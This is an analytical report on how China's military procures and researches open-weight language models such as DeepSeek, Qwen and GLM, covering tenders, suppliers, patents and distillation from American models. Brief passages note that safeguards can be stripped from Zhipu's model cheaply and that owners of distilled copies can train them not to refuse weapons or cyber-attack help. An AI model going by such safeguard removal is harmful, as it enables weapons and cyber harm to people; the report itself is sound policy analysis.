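In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province published a notice for a cyber range, a closed environment where staff practise without touching real computer systems. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and provide functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the army is exploring Chinese models to improve its cyber operations. That is a reasonable reading, but a range is a training facility, and people learning to defend a network also need a simulated attacker. The request shows an interest in AI that can attack,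 but it is not evidence that the unit has used DeepSeek against anyone.

### One cyber range or two?

The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July for a military cyber range that would use DeepSeek. According to IANS, the unit wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", phrases that CSET also found in the Anhui notice.

The two notices could belong to one project even though their dates do not match. PLA units sometimes announce what they intend to buy before they invite bids, and CSET collects both kinds of notice. The Anhui unit might have announced its plan in March 2025 and opened bidding in July. It might also have failed to find a supplier and tried again, either that summer or a year later. Alternatively, a second unit could have copied the first one's specification.

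The year of the July notice is also unclear. If it was a follow-up to the Anhui notice, 2025 fits better, but IANS's report suggests 2026. IANS does not mention Anhui or name the project, and either detail might have settled the year. For now, it is safer to count one range than two.

Jamestown's totals count "distinct procurement documents", and a single project can generate several, so dozens of notices may represent a smaller number of systems.

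### Sixteen H100 chips and an American model

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States has banned from export to China since 2022. The laboratory wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which is roughly the study of how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use two language models, which it called "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B".

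McFaul and Bresnick cite this request as evidence that the army still wants American chips, but do not identify the models further. "DeepSeek-70B" is almost certainly the distilled version of Llama. By May 2025 DeepSeek had published only one model with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The closest alternative, a 67-billion-parameter model from 2023, was long out of date.

If so, the laboratory was asking for American chips for use with a model that was also largely American. This is not clear from the short name, and the staff who wrote the request may not have known or cared. Meta's ban on military use also covered that generation of Llama, but Meta could not enforce it here or against the makers of ChatBIT.

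"Qwen-32B" is harder to identify, because Alibaba had published several models of that size by then and DeepSeek had distilled R1 into one of them.

Three H100s could hold the weights of both models, but the laboratory asked for sixteen. Full fine-tuning of the larger model would take about 1,120 GB of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total. The size of the order suggests that the laboratory planned to train the model further on its own data, but it may have wanted the extra chips for physical simulations, or simply have asked for two standard servers with eight chips each.

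It is not known whether anyone supplied the chips. Without them, the laboratory could still have downloaded both models and run them on a few older or Chinese chips, but full fine-tuning would have been much harder. Export controls could therefore slow this project without stopping the army from getting the models.

### Four models on a network without internet

The May notice that names four model families was a request for comments on a planned purchase, an earlier stage than a tender. The army wanted to use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax to write software and build AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks. All four had to work entirely on an internal military network with no connection to the internet.

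Of all the published requests, this one depends most clearly on local deployment. Programmers elsewhere often use hosted coding assistants, but an army writing secret software cannot allow that. A developer could sell the army a closed model to run on its own machines, as Zhipu does for some customers, but the army would have to negotiate with each company separately. All four developers publish their model weights, so a single integrator could supply everything.

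Listing several models also protects the buyer. One model may be better at long programs and another at following instructions, and their ranking changes every few months. A unit that builds its system to accept any of them can replace the weakest without rebuilding the system.

Mentions of Qwen may have become more common recently. In 2025 Reuters found twelve tenders that referred to DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Three of the later notices cited by the House committees mention Qwen, always alongside DeepSeek, and the medical buyer would accept either. The committees chose these examples, so the notices cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that some military buyers regard the leading Chinese models as interchangeable.

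A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders do not prove this, because an integrator could fulfil any of them with downloaded model files, without DeepSeek's help.

In a civilian parallel from the House investigation, Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States. Both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The committees' evidence of direct contact between the army and a developer, a series of visits to Zhipu's offices, does not come from procurement notices.

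### How far the tenders can be trusted

A tender may name a model only as an example. The Anhui unit asked for a range that worked with "DeepSeek and other large models". This only requires compatibility, so a supplier might meet it with a different model and a connector for DeepSeek. Fashion probably also played a part. Cheung and Lau write that Chinese sources present DeepSeek's success as a political achievement, a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty". An officer drafting a purchase request in 2025 had good reasons to name DeepSeek even if any capable model would have done.

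Searching tenders for model names also misses a lot. Several of the tenders from 2023 and 2024 call for a "large language model" without specifying which, and the supplier may have installed an open one. Suppliers can also sell an open model under their own name. People who study the PLA therefore have the same difficulty that the House committees complain about in the United States, where a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products without any sign of its origin.

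The public record omits classified purchases, which probably tilts it towards office work, research and experiments, and away from the systems that the army considers most important. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among their 9,000 tenders, but they were surprised by how openly the army described its plans for cyber attack, psychological warfare and operations in space. They think the army is this open because it needs bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry, which would not otherwise know about the work.

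The published examples also reflect the reviewers' choices. McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for limits on chip exports, and the House chairmen for restrictions on Chinese models, so neither had much reason to dwell on routine purchases. No one has published a breakdown of model-naming tenders by purpose. Probasco and colleagues decided against one even for AI tenders in general, because many notices are vague and others cover several tasks. Readers therefore can't tell whether a typical request for DeepSeek is closer to the propaganda system or to the medical records.

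Most of the AI tenders in CSET's study have fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that many are trials and that the army expects some to fail. Open-weight models suit such trials because a supplier can download one, connect it to a unit's files and deliver a prototype in time.

Many of the notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met that condition in 2025, but an older company could bid with DeepSeek's open-weight model.

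The largest gap in the evidence is whether the army used the systems it requested. McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show "the PLA is deploying those models". Requests alone cannot show that, and they acknowledge in the same article that public procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the army has adopted. Probasco and colleagues are more careful and say that the tenders do not reveal whether any proposal led to a working system. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its documents existed. The House committees, which also received classified briefings, did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

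Cheung and Lau found that some requests had led to contracts for companies to build DeepSeek-based tools for the army. Most of these companies were private, but state-owned firms and research institutes still lead the army's AI contracts overall, according to McFaul and colleagues.

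## The companies that bring the models to the army

The integrators that bring open-weight models to the army are part of a larger market of companies selling it AI. The main public evidence about this market is the PLA's award notices. The CSET study by McFaul and colleagues covers 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024, probably the largest such collection in any public study. These notices predate DeepSeek's R1, so they describe the market R1 entered and don't show which firms now sell it.

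### How CSET identified the suppliers

The researchers searched procurement records for several hundred Chinese terms, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked each result in two ways. One check looked for certain words in the project's title, including some as general as "data", "server" and "experiment". The other used an OpenAI model to decide whether the notice met the study's definition of AI. If the two checks agreed, the researchers accepted the result. If not, a person read the notice and decided. The researchers also used the OpenAI model to extract the winner, the price and the names of other bidders, and staff checked some of the extracted data by hand.

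The definition is broad, so many of the winners sell drones or training simulators and may never have handled a language model.

The notices list 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at only the 338 that won two or more. They checked each one's website and business registers and sorted the organisations into three groups: state-owned enterprises, research institutions and non-traditional vendors, which are companies that do not report state ownership.

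Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is roughly the price of one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Small contracts can still be worth winning because they can lead to unadvertised, invitation-only work for the army, and registered military suppliers also get subsidies.

The army published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which does not match their counts.) The total value rose by only 12.5%, so the market grew through more contracts rather than larger ones.

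### State firms still win most of the money

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Non-traditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The values cover only contracts with a published price. The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on their total and average values and on the 21% of their notices that give no price.

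Non-traditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners. They won nearly half of the group's contracts but only 26% of the money, while state-owned enterprises won 63% of the money. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences together won 92. Only one non-traditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more.

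The three-quarters figure also depends on how the researchers counted. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. This makes sense for measuring a conglomerate's power, but it counts a state group with dozens of institutes as a single supplier. If most of the merged organisations belonged to state groups or the academy, non-traditional vendors could have made up as little as 55% of the original 439.

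McFaul and colleagues also found that non-traditional vendors and research institutions each won 61% of the contracts they bid for, while state-owned enterprises won 63%. In their view, this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. They acknowledge that each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so many failed bids are missing. The comparison also leaves out every company that bid repeatedly and won once or never, so it doesn't measure how hard it is for newcomers to enter the market.

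### How private the private suppliers are

Two-thirds of non-traditional vendors were founded after 2010, and most have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have promised to invest.

But a company in this group can still be close to the state. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. The United States put iFlytek under export restrictions in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital's contracts include a speech-processing and translation system, one of the most common military uses of language models.

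Another example is the drone maker Sichuan Tengden. Its founder helped design the J-10 fighter as a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in the company. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues treat Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion, and they accept that many other companies in the group almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

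The well-known model developers do not appear to have been the army's usual suppliers in these years. Only five of the repeat winners have their headquarters in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, compared with 97 in Beijing.

DataExa, a Xiamen company that sells software to the army, the central bank and China Mobile, is closer to the language-model business. In March 2026 it launched MilClaw, a military version of the publicly available AI agent OpenClaw, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. In adapting an existing agent for military use, DataExa works much like an integrator.

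### 100 Trust, from coal country to the Cyberspace Force

Private companies won most of the contracts that involve DeepSeek's models, according to Cheung and Lau's Jamestown study, the main source on these contracts. Cheung and Lau do not say how many contracts they counted. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a computer company in Taiyuan.

100 Trust is a private company working in areas that state firms dominate. It is eligible for classified projects. Cheung and Lau also describe it as the only wholly private company in *xinchuang*, a programme to replace foreign computers and software with Chinese ones. It builds its machines mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the company advertises its reliance on Chinese components such as Ascend.

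Cheung and Lau write that 100 Trust's defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), are all for AI hardware. The buyers include the PLA and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles. The company therefore seems to sell mostly servers that can run DeepSeek's models. It may also load and adapt the models, but for a "DeepSeek server" that work could be little more than copying the published files onto the disks before delivery.

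Cheung and Lau infer from these orders that the army's traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand for Chinese AI hardware. That is possible, but 100 Trust may instead have offered a lower price or faster delivery.

In February 2026 the army banned 100 Trust from all military procurement for one year. Charles Sun, a policy analyst, reported the case in The Diplomat in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). The procurement department of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's cyber branch, announced on 8 February that the company had submitted falsified materials in a bid. The ban also covers the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid. If the army has kept to those terms, the ban is still in force.

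Sun writes that the company had 266 employees and said Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. He argues that the army wants AI systems faster than anyone can check the suppliers, which rewards small companies for speed and tempts them to exaggerate. But he does not say which documents were false or whether the bid involved DeepSeek. He also calls such violations common in PLA procurement, so the case may have little to do with AI. It does show that the army checks at least some of its bidders, and that a company can win large contracts and hold a security clearance without being honest about what it offers.

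The evidence does not support Charles Sun's wider conclusion that private firms are "doing most of the delivering" in military AI. Award notices show who won contracts, not who delivered, and in CSET's data the state firms won far more money. Sun writes that 338 entities won AI contracts, but that figure counts only those that won at least two. He also refers to "hundreds" of DeepSeek tenders, where Cheung and Lau found dozens. Of the two projects he cites that Reuters described, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, built the autonomous combat-support vehicle, and university researchers in Xi'an built the tool for assessing battlefield scenarios.

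Sun explains more persuasively why small companies can compete. When every bidder can download the same model, the advantage goes to whoever can install and adapt it fastest. Cheung and Lau describe state groups as slower to adopt new technology.

### The visits to Zhipu

The army may also deal with some developers directly. The best-known recent evidence concerns Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in a joint report in November 2026 that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, according to IANS.

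The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and their public annex on the subject is at most a page long. A separate classified annex may contain more.

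The visits may have been sales meetings, since a military unit had already asked for GLM in 2024. The bureau might also have wanted help from Zhipu's engineers with a model it already had, or a look at one the company had not yet released. It might instead have come to warn the company about foreign spies. Repeated visits make a one-off warning less likely, but they would fit either buying software or planning cyber operations together.

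Zhipu's published models would interest a cyber unit. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest one could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The bureau could therefore get the model and remove its restrictions without speaking to Zhipu. If the visits provided anything of military value, it was probably something the public release does not include, such as staff time, training data or early access.

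Four of the company's founders had earlier worked on an AI project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Seyfferth (2026) summarised for the German site Dr. Web. This makes a relationship with the security services more plausible, but a research grant is not evidence that the company later worked for a cyber unit.

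IANS's story on the visits includes no response from Zhipu. When the US Commerce Department put the company under export restrictions in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernisation, Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba are accused of

The accusation against DeepSeek is more serious but has less public evidence. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that its support went beyond access to its open models. The official said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but did not publish any contracts, name the institutions or describe the services. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

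Two months earlier, the House Select Committee on China had called DeepSeek's ties to Chinese government interests "significant". Claims Journal (2025) reports that the committee used corporate filings to link DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. Many large Chinese technology companies have similar commercial and research connections. These connections would make it easier for the state to ask DeepSeek for help with military work, but they do not show that it has asked.

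Alibaba could help the army in more ways than DeepSeek because it also runs China's largest cloud-computing business. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that a White House memo alleged that Alibaba gave the PLA customer data and AI services and supported operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "complete nonsense". Such help would not require Qwen to be an open-weight model, because an army working with Alibaba could also use the company's closed models and data centres.

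In a letter of 18 December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) welcomed reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had told Congress in October that Alibaba belonged on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba replied that it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy.

Alibaba has denied the claims against it, and DeepSeek has not responded publicly. The claims about both companies rest mostly on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. The official who accused DeepSeek may well have had good evidence, but the army's tenders do not provide it.

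### Did military-civil fusion create this market?

McFaul and colleagues cannot tell whether the policy is responsible, so they write only that Beijing's efforts to bring in new suppliers "may be yielding results". The Wall Street Journal was slightly more confident, writing in a story on the spread of suppliers (republished by Magzter) that the campaign "appears to be producing results".

The timing offers some support for the idea that MCF encouraged the founding of these companies. Of the 243 non-traditional vendors, 73 began between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was building up MCF, and Tengden dates from 2016. But Chinese technology companies were booming generally in those years, and McFaul and colleagues say their data give little insight into why anyone founded these firms. Many of the older firms started selling AI only after the recent surge in the technology, which suggests that they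 were following demand.

Some private companies still find the army a difficult customer. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's digest, summarises an August 2026 South China Morning Post article in which an employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained that strict cost controls and long procurement cycles made it hard for private firms to secure long-term research money. Integrators that use open-weight models need less of this money because the developers have already paid for the most expensive research.

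The United States has no equivalent policy, and its armed forces also buy AI from private companies. An Asia Times article therefore argues that the rivalry is less about MCF than about how well each country mobilises its private sector. The comparison is limited because a Chinese company would find it much harder than an American one to refuse the army in public. The same article reports that the Trump administration declared the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 because it would not remove safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The American case still shows that a large private market in military AI can develop without a fusion policy.

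Military-civil fusion probably contributed most by letting outsiders bid. A company like 100 Trust needed a public website listing tenders and a way to qualify for classified work, and the reforms expanded both. The company had a competitive language-model system to offer in 2025 because of DeepSeek's published weights and Huawei's chips, not because of the reforms.

Researchers cannot separate these causes using CSET's figures because the figures begin in 2023, eight years after MCF became a national strategy. To measure the policy's effect, they would need comparable award notices from before 2015, when the army bought little AI and published much less about its purchases.

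## Military research papers and patents

Papers and patents are weak evidence of what the Chinese army has in service, but they give the most detail. Researchers often explain which model they started from, how they changed it and what went wrong, whereas a purchase notice may mention DeepSeek in a single line. Military institutes, arms makers and universities have published designs for systems that plan battles, coordinate drones and write intelligence reports. Few of these projects are known to have got beyond a prototype or a simulation.

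### A vehicle and a battle planner

In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek's model powers it, according to Reuters, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an early example of how China would use AI to catch up with the United States. Norinco did not reply to Reuters, and it is unclear what the model does in the vehicle. A language model would be poorly suited to steering at that speed, so other software almost certainly does the driving.

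Norinco evidently built at least one P60, so the project is further along than most described in research papers. Its public launch does not show that the army has bought any.

Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems into vehicles for Norinco and others, published a white paper in the same month to promote its services. The company wrote that its technology, built on Huawei chips, could quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to act on them.

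Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with different terrain and forces, in 48 seconds. They wrote that a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify these claims.

There is reason to doubt both the 48 hours given for human planners and the 48 seconds given for the system to assess 10,000 scenarios, and neither figure shows how good the assessments were. Planners would have 17 seconds per scenario, far too little to weigh up terrain and deployments, so the researchers probably estimated the human time instead of measuring it. The system would have to assess 208 scenarios a second. If DeepSeek's model wrote just 100 tokens about each, it would produce more than 20,000 tokens a second, more than a standard eight-chip server usually manages with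 a model of that size. More plausibly, the language model sets up the scenarios and explains the results, while an ordinary simulation program does the calculations. Such a program could run 10,000 simple cases in 48 seconds without a language model.

*An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a written description of an army engagement into a simulation scenario. A language model breaks the description into sections, and several AI agents extract the elements the simulation needs and link them in a network of facts. A search program matches those facts to ready-made templates, and the model joins the pieces into a complete scenario. On one test set, the method was faster and more accurate than the alternatives. It could save staff a lot of preparation, though the test does not show whether the simulated battles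 resemble real ones.

### Drone swarms and robot dogs

Beihang University in Beijing, a centre of military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions. The swarm would target drones and light aircraft, which the army calls "low, slow, small" targets. Reuters saw about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and follow targets or fly in formation with little human help, but did not report how many involve a language model. Armies were using image software to recognise targets in video long before DeepSeek existed.

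Some of this work is published in English. *Research on the Construction and Resource Optimization* (2025), published in the journal *Drones*, covers a drone command system built around language models. Its authors work at Beihang, the Air Force Engineering University, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and a numbered PLA unit, making it another case of a civilian university, here Beihang, contributing to military work.

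The robot dogs are less clearly connected to any language model. In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied them. The armed Unitree robots that state television showed in exercises were part of a different project.

### Designs for intelligence work

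Language models are better suited to intelligence work than to driving or flying, because much of intelligence work is reading and writing. Haver found several patent applications in this field. The most ambitious comes from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, which belongs to Norinco. The academy applied in October 2024 and received the patent in May 2025.

The inventors start from the open ChatGLM models. They would collect five kinds of material: public sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. Engineers would sort this material into nine datasets and use them to build two more. One would be a searchable store of the latest intelligence, from which the system would add relevant material to each prompt. The other would contain instruction data for fine-tuning the model, which military specialists would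 check and periodically update. Prepared prompts would then give the model a role, such as open-source analyst, along with a task, background, data and the kind of report to write.

A company could build a customer-service assistant in much the same way. The difficulty is getting the data, because the ordnance academy's design needs spies' reports and intercepted signals, which are among the most secret material the state holds. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained of a shortage of suitable text for training models on defence technology, partly because state secrets are hard to use for that purpose.

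Haver's examples are the best public evidence of which models military developers were considering before DeepSeek released R1. All six applications below date from June to December 2024.

| Applicant | Models named | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco's ordnance academy | ChatGLM | All stages of intelligence work |
| Academy of Military Science, information research centre | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Chinese briefs from English websites |
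| Academy of Military Science, systems engineering institute | GPT-4, Claude, Llama, ChatGLM and others | Intelligence summaries |
| Academy of Military Science, war research institute | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Records of political and economic events |
| NUDT | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | Processing satellite data |
| DataExa | Qwen | A fine-tuned military model |

An applicant may name a model in a patent without having used it. The systems engineering institute also listed Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models that Google DeepMind never released to the public. In April 2024 Norinco's academy applied for a patent on using OpenAI's video generator Sora for "cognitive warfare", eight months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public. The academy received the patent a year later.

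Haver considers it very likely (a probability of roughly 80% to 95%) that the army has used Chinese and foreign models for this work, and likely (roughly 55% to 80%) that it has bought such tools. These terms follow a scale that American intelligence agencies use. Haver says it is unclear how much the army will rely on the tools and whether they will help.

Confidence dropped because Haver could find few purchases. Among hundreds of apparent references to generative AI in procurement records, only three were likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence, and another fifteen were too vague to judge. One of the three was for a system to spot signs of disease outbreaks online.

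TRS, a data contractor, claims to have supplied the army with a DeepSeek-based tool. Its annual report for 2024 indicates that its customers included the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology. Both are teaching and research institutions, so the claim, even if accurate, does not show that a field unit has the tool.

### What the army's own researchers think

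PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Cheung and Lau found that many of the supporters are at NUDT, the army's leading technical university. These supporters argue that DeepSeek needs less computing power than rival models and can run on Huawei's Ascend and Kirin chips, which would free the army from foreign suppliers. They also want to use DeepSeek in electronic warfare, to combine radar, satellite and drone data into a live picture of enemy signals.

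The figures in these papers deserve some caution. According to one NUDT paper, training DeepSeek's model took about 40% less energy than training a GPT-4-class system with the same accuracy. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's energy use, so the comparison must rest on an estimate. The saving also matters more to DeepSeek than to the army, which downloads the model already trained.

Other researchers wrote that DeepSeek's model is an eighth the size of GPT-4 and could therefore run on a drone. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the full R1 is too large for a drone whatever the ratio. Kirin chips, which are mainly for phones, and similar hardware could run only a small distilled version. The 7-billion-parameter version needs 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 3.5 GB when compressed, and is much weaker than the full R1.

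The army's researchers have not switched to Chinese chips as fully as supporters of the switch would like. Reuters looked at two years of patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and seven universities with close defence ties, and found 35 that cited Nvidia's A100 and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend.

A senior official at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was already using DeepSeek and that it offered new methods for aeronautical research. This is one of the few public statements that describe current use, though the users were engineers doing desk work.

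Critics at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy say R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles. According to Cheung and Lau, they consider V3 more compact and better suited to the job, but with shallower reasoning. V3 sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, including over-aggressive target assignments. The claim about size is mistaken. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so the two are the same size. V3 usually finishes sooner because it writes shorter answers, but it would not fit on a small vehicle either. Someone may have confused it with a distilled version.

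The complaint about target assignments is more serious, and small tests cannot settle it. Evaluators at defence research institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and that samples were too small for statistical confidence. If a system completes 30 trials without a dangerous recommendation, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real combat.

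A researcher who wants the army to adopt DeepSeek may still doubt that it is ready. Cheung and Lau cite the same NUDT paper for the 40% saving and for a warning about the risks of open models, such as leaked data and tampering. The NUDT researchers propose extra checks, including digital watermarks and stronger logins. The article Cheung and Lau cite for DeepSeek's small size is also one of their sources for its weaknesses.

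Similar doubts predate R1. According to Haver, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. An article in PLA Daily that August compared large models to encyclopedias, which cannot replace fresh intelligence. Haver adds that a model trained on reports slanted toward the party line will produce more of them, a problem that army researchers might find harder to raise.

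In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe their system for command and control. It can quickly draft several plans in the correct format, but they write that the plans may contain invented facts and are of limited practical use. When a sample question asks for the steps by which a commander reaches a decision, the model lists five steps and includes carrying out the decision as the last.

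### American models as teachers

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. The story, which AsiaOne published in Singapore as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), drew on more than 80 papers and patents. Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more. Cheung's own account is *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

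The figure of 80 covers research on distillation in general. In one paper, NUDT researchers shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets with its communications cut. In another, the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation. The published accounts do not indicate that either model was trained on an American chatbot's outputs. Other papers are about attacking models or removing watermarks that might reveal that a model is a copy. Neither Reuters nor Cheung says how many projects used American outputs, and they describe only a few in detail.

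Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, to copy step-by-step reasoning from OpenAI's InstructGPT. They collected eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write example texts for a program that sorts social media posts. The program learned to label posts, a much narrower skill than Claude's.

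These teacher models are old or small, since InstructGPT dates from 2022 and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers show a minimum of what researchers can do now. Qiu and colleagues, for example, submitted their paper in November 2024, and it appeared online in March 2026. But the delay doesn't show whether the unpublished work is better.

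### The paper from Unit 96941

The best-known case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96. According to Reuters, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code and trained a Chinese model on the results.

*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that summarises a piece of code in one sentence. According to the abstract, many organisations cannot accept sending their code to an outside company, so the researchers used sample outputs from GPT-3.5 to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters. They reported that it matched GPT-3.5 at this task.

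Their abstract follows, almost sentence for sentence, the abstract of an American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, by Su and McMillan (2023) of the University of Notre Dame. The American paper described the same problem and solution, with a model of the same size. Su and McMillan asked GPT-3.5 to describe 2.15 million pieces of public Java code, trained smaller models on the descriptions, and published everything, including the descriptions.

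If the unit followed the same method, it did not need to show OpenAI any military code. It could have trained on public code and then used the finished model on secret code inside its own network. It may not have contacted OpenAI at all, because the Notre Dame data was free to download.

The abstract does not name the base model. Reuters calls it domestic, but it is the same size as jam, a Notre Dame model trained on 52 million pieces of Java code. The PLA's copy of an American model may therefore also have had an American base. The other published accounts of distillation from American models seldom identify the base. Haver's patents are more informative, and most of the open models in them belong to the ChatGLM, Llama or Qwen families.

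### What a copy gains and loses

The unit would gain a useful tool that needs very little hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 350-million-parameter model take up 0.7 GB, and Su and McMillan ran theirs on a single 16 GB chip. If an average piece of code takes 200 tokens, generating all 2.15 million descriptions used to train their model would have cost about $1,000 or less at OpenAI's June 2023 prices.

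Programmers preferred descriptions written by GPT-3.5, the teacher model, to those written by the software's own developers in 80% of cases.

In return, the copy is less versatile. Su and McMillan stress that a small model can match a large one by specialising in a single task, but should not be expected to do everything well. The copy can also get details wrong. In one of their examples, a piece of code reports an error if the requested end time is earlier than the current time, but the copy wrote that the error occurs if the time "is not found". A programmer might catch that, but an officer reading a summary of an intercepted message could not check the original unless the system kept it.

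A distilled model also stops learning from its teacher once training ends. In ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, described distillation as moving selected abilities into a cheaper system, "not achieving independence from frontier AI".

Anthropic told Reuters that a copy may also lack the original's safeguards. This is probably an advantage for a military user, because a hosted model may refuse to help with a weapon or a cyber attack, and the owner of a copy can train it not to refuse.

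### Beijing's reply

China rejects the American accusations. It says Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American companies use similar methods. Moonshot has denied the Trump administration's claim that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation, and credits its own innovations.

These replies concern commercial competition. When Reuters asked about the military papers, neither China's foreign ministry nor the PLA answered. The American complaint is about taking outputs without permission. Distillation itself is common among companies everywhere, and DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1.

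Chinese academics have gone further than the government. In a Fudan University article, researchers interpret the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models. A legal scholar at Xiangtan University, whom Cheung quotes, considers American bans on distillation practically unenforceable. He proposes that China let its companies copy foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. Beijing has not adopted the idea.

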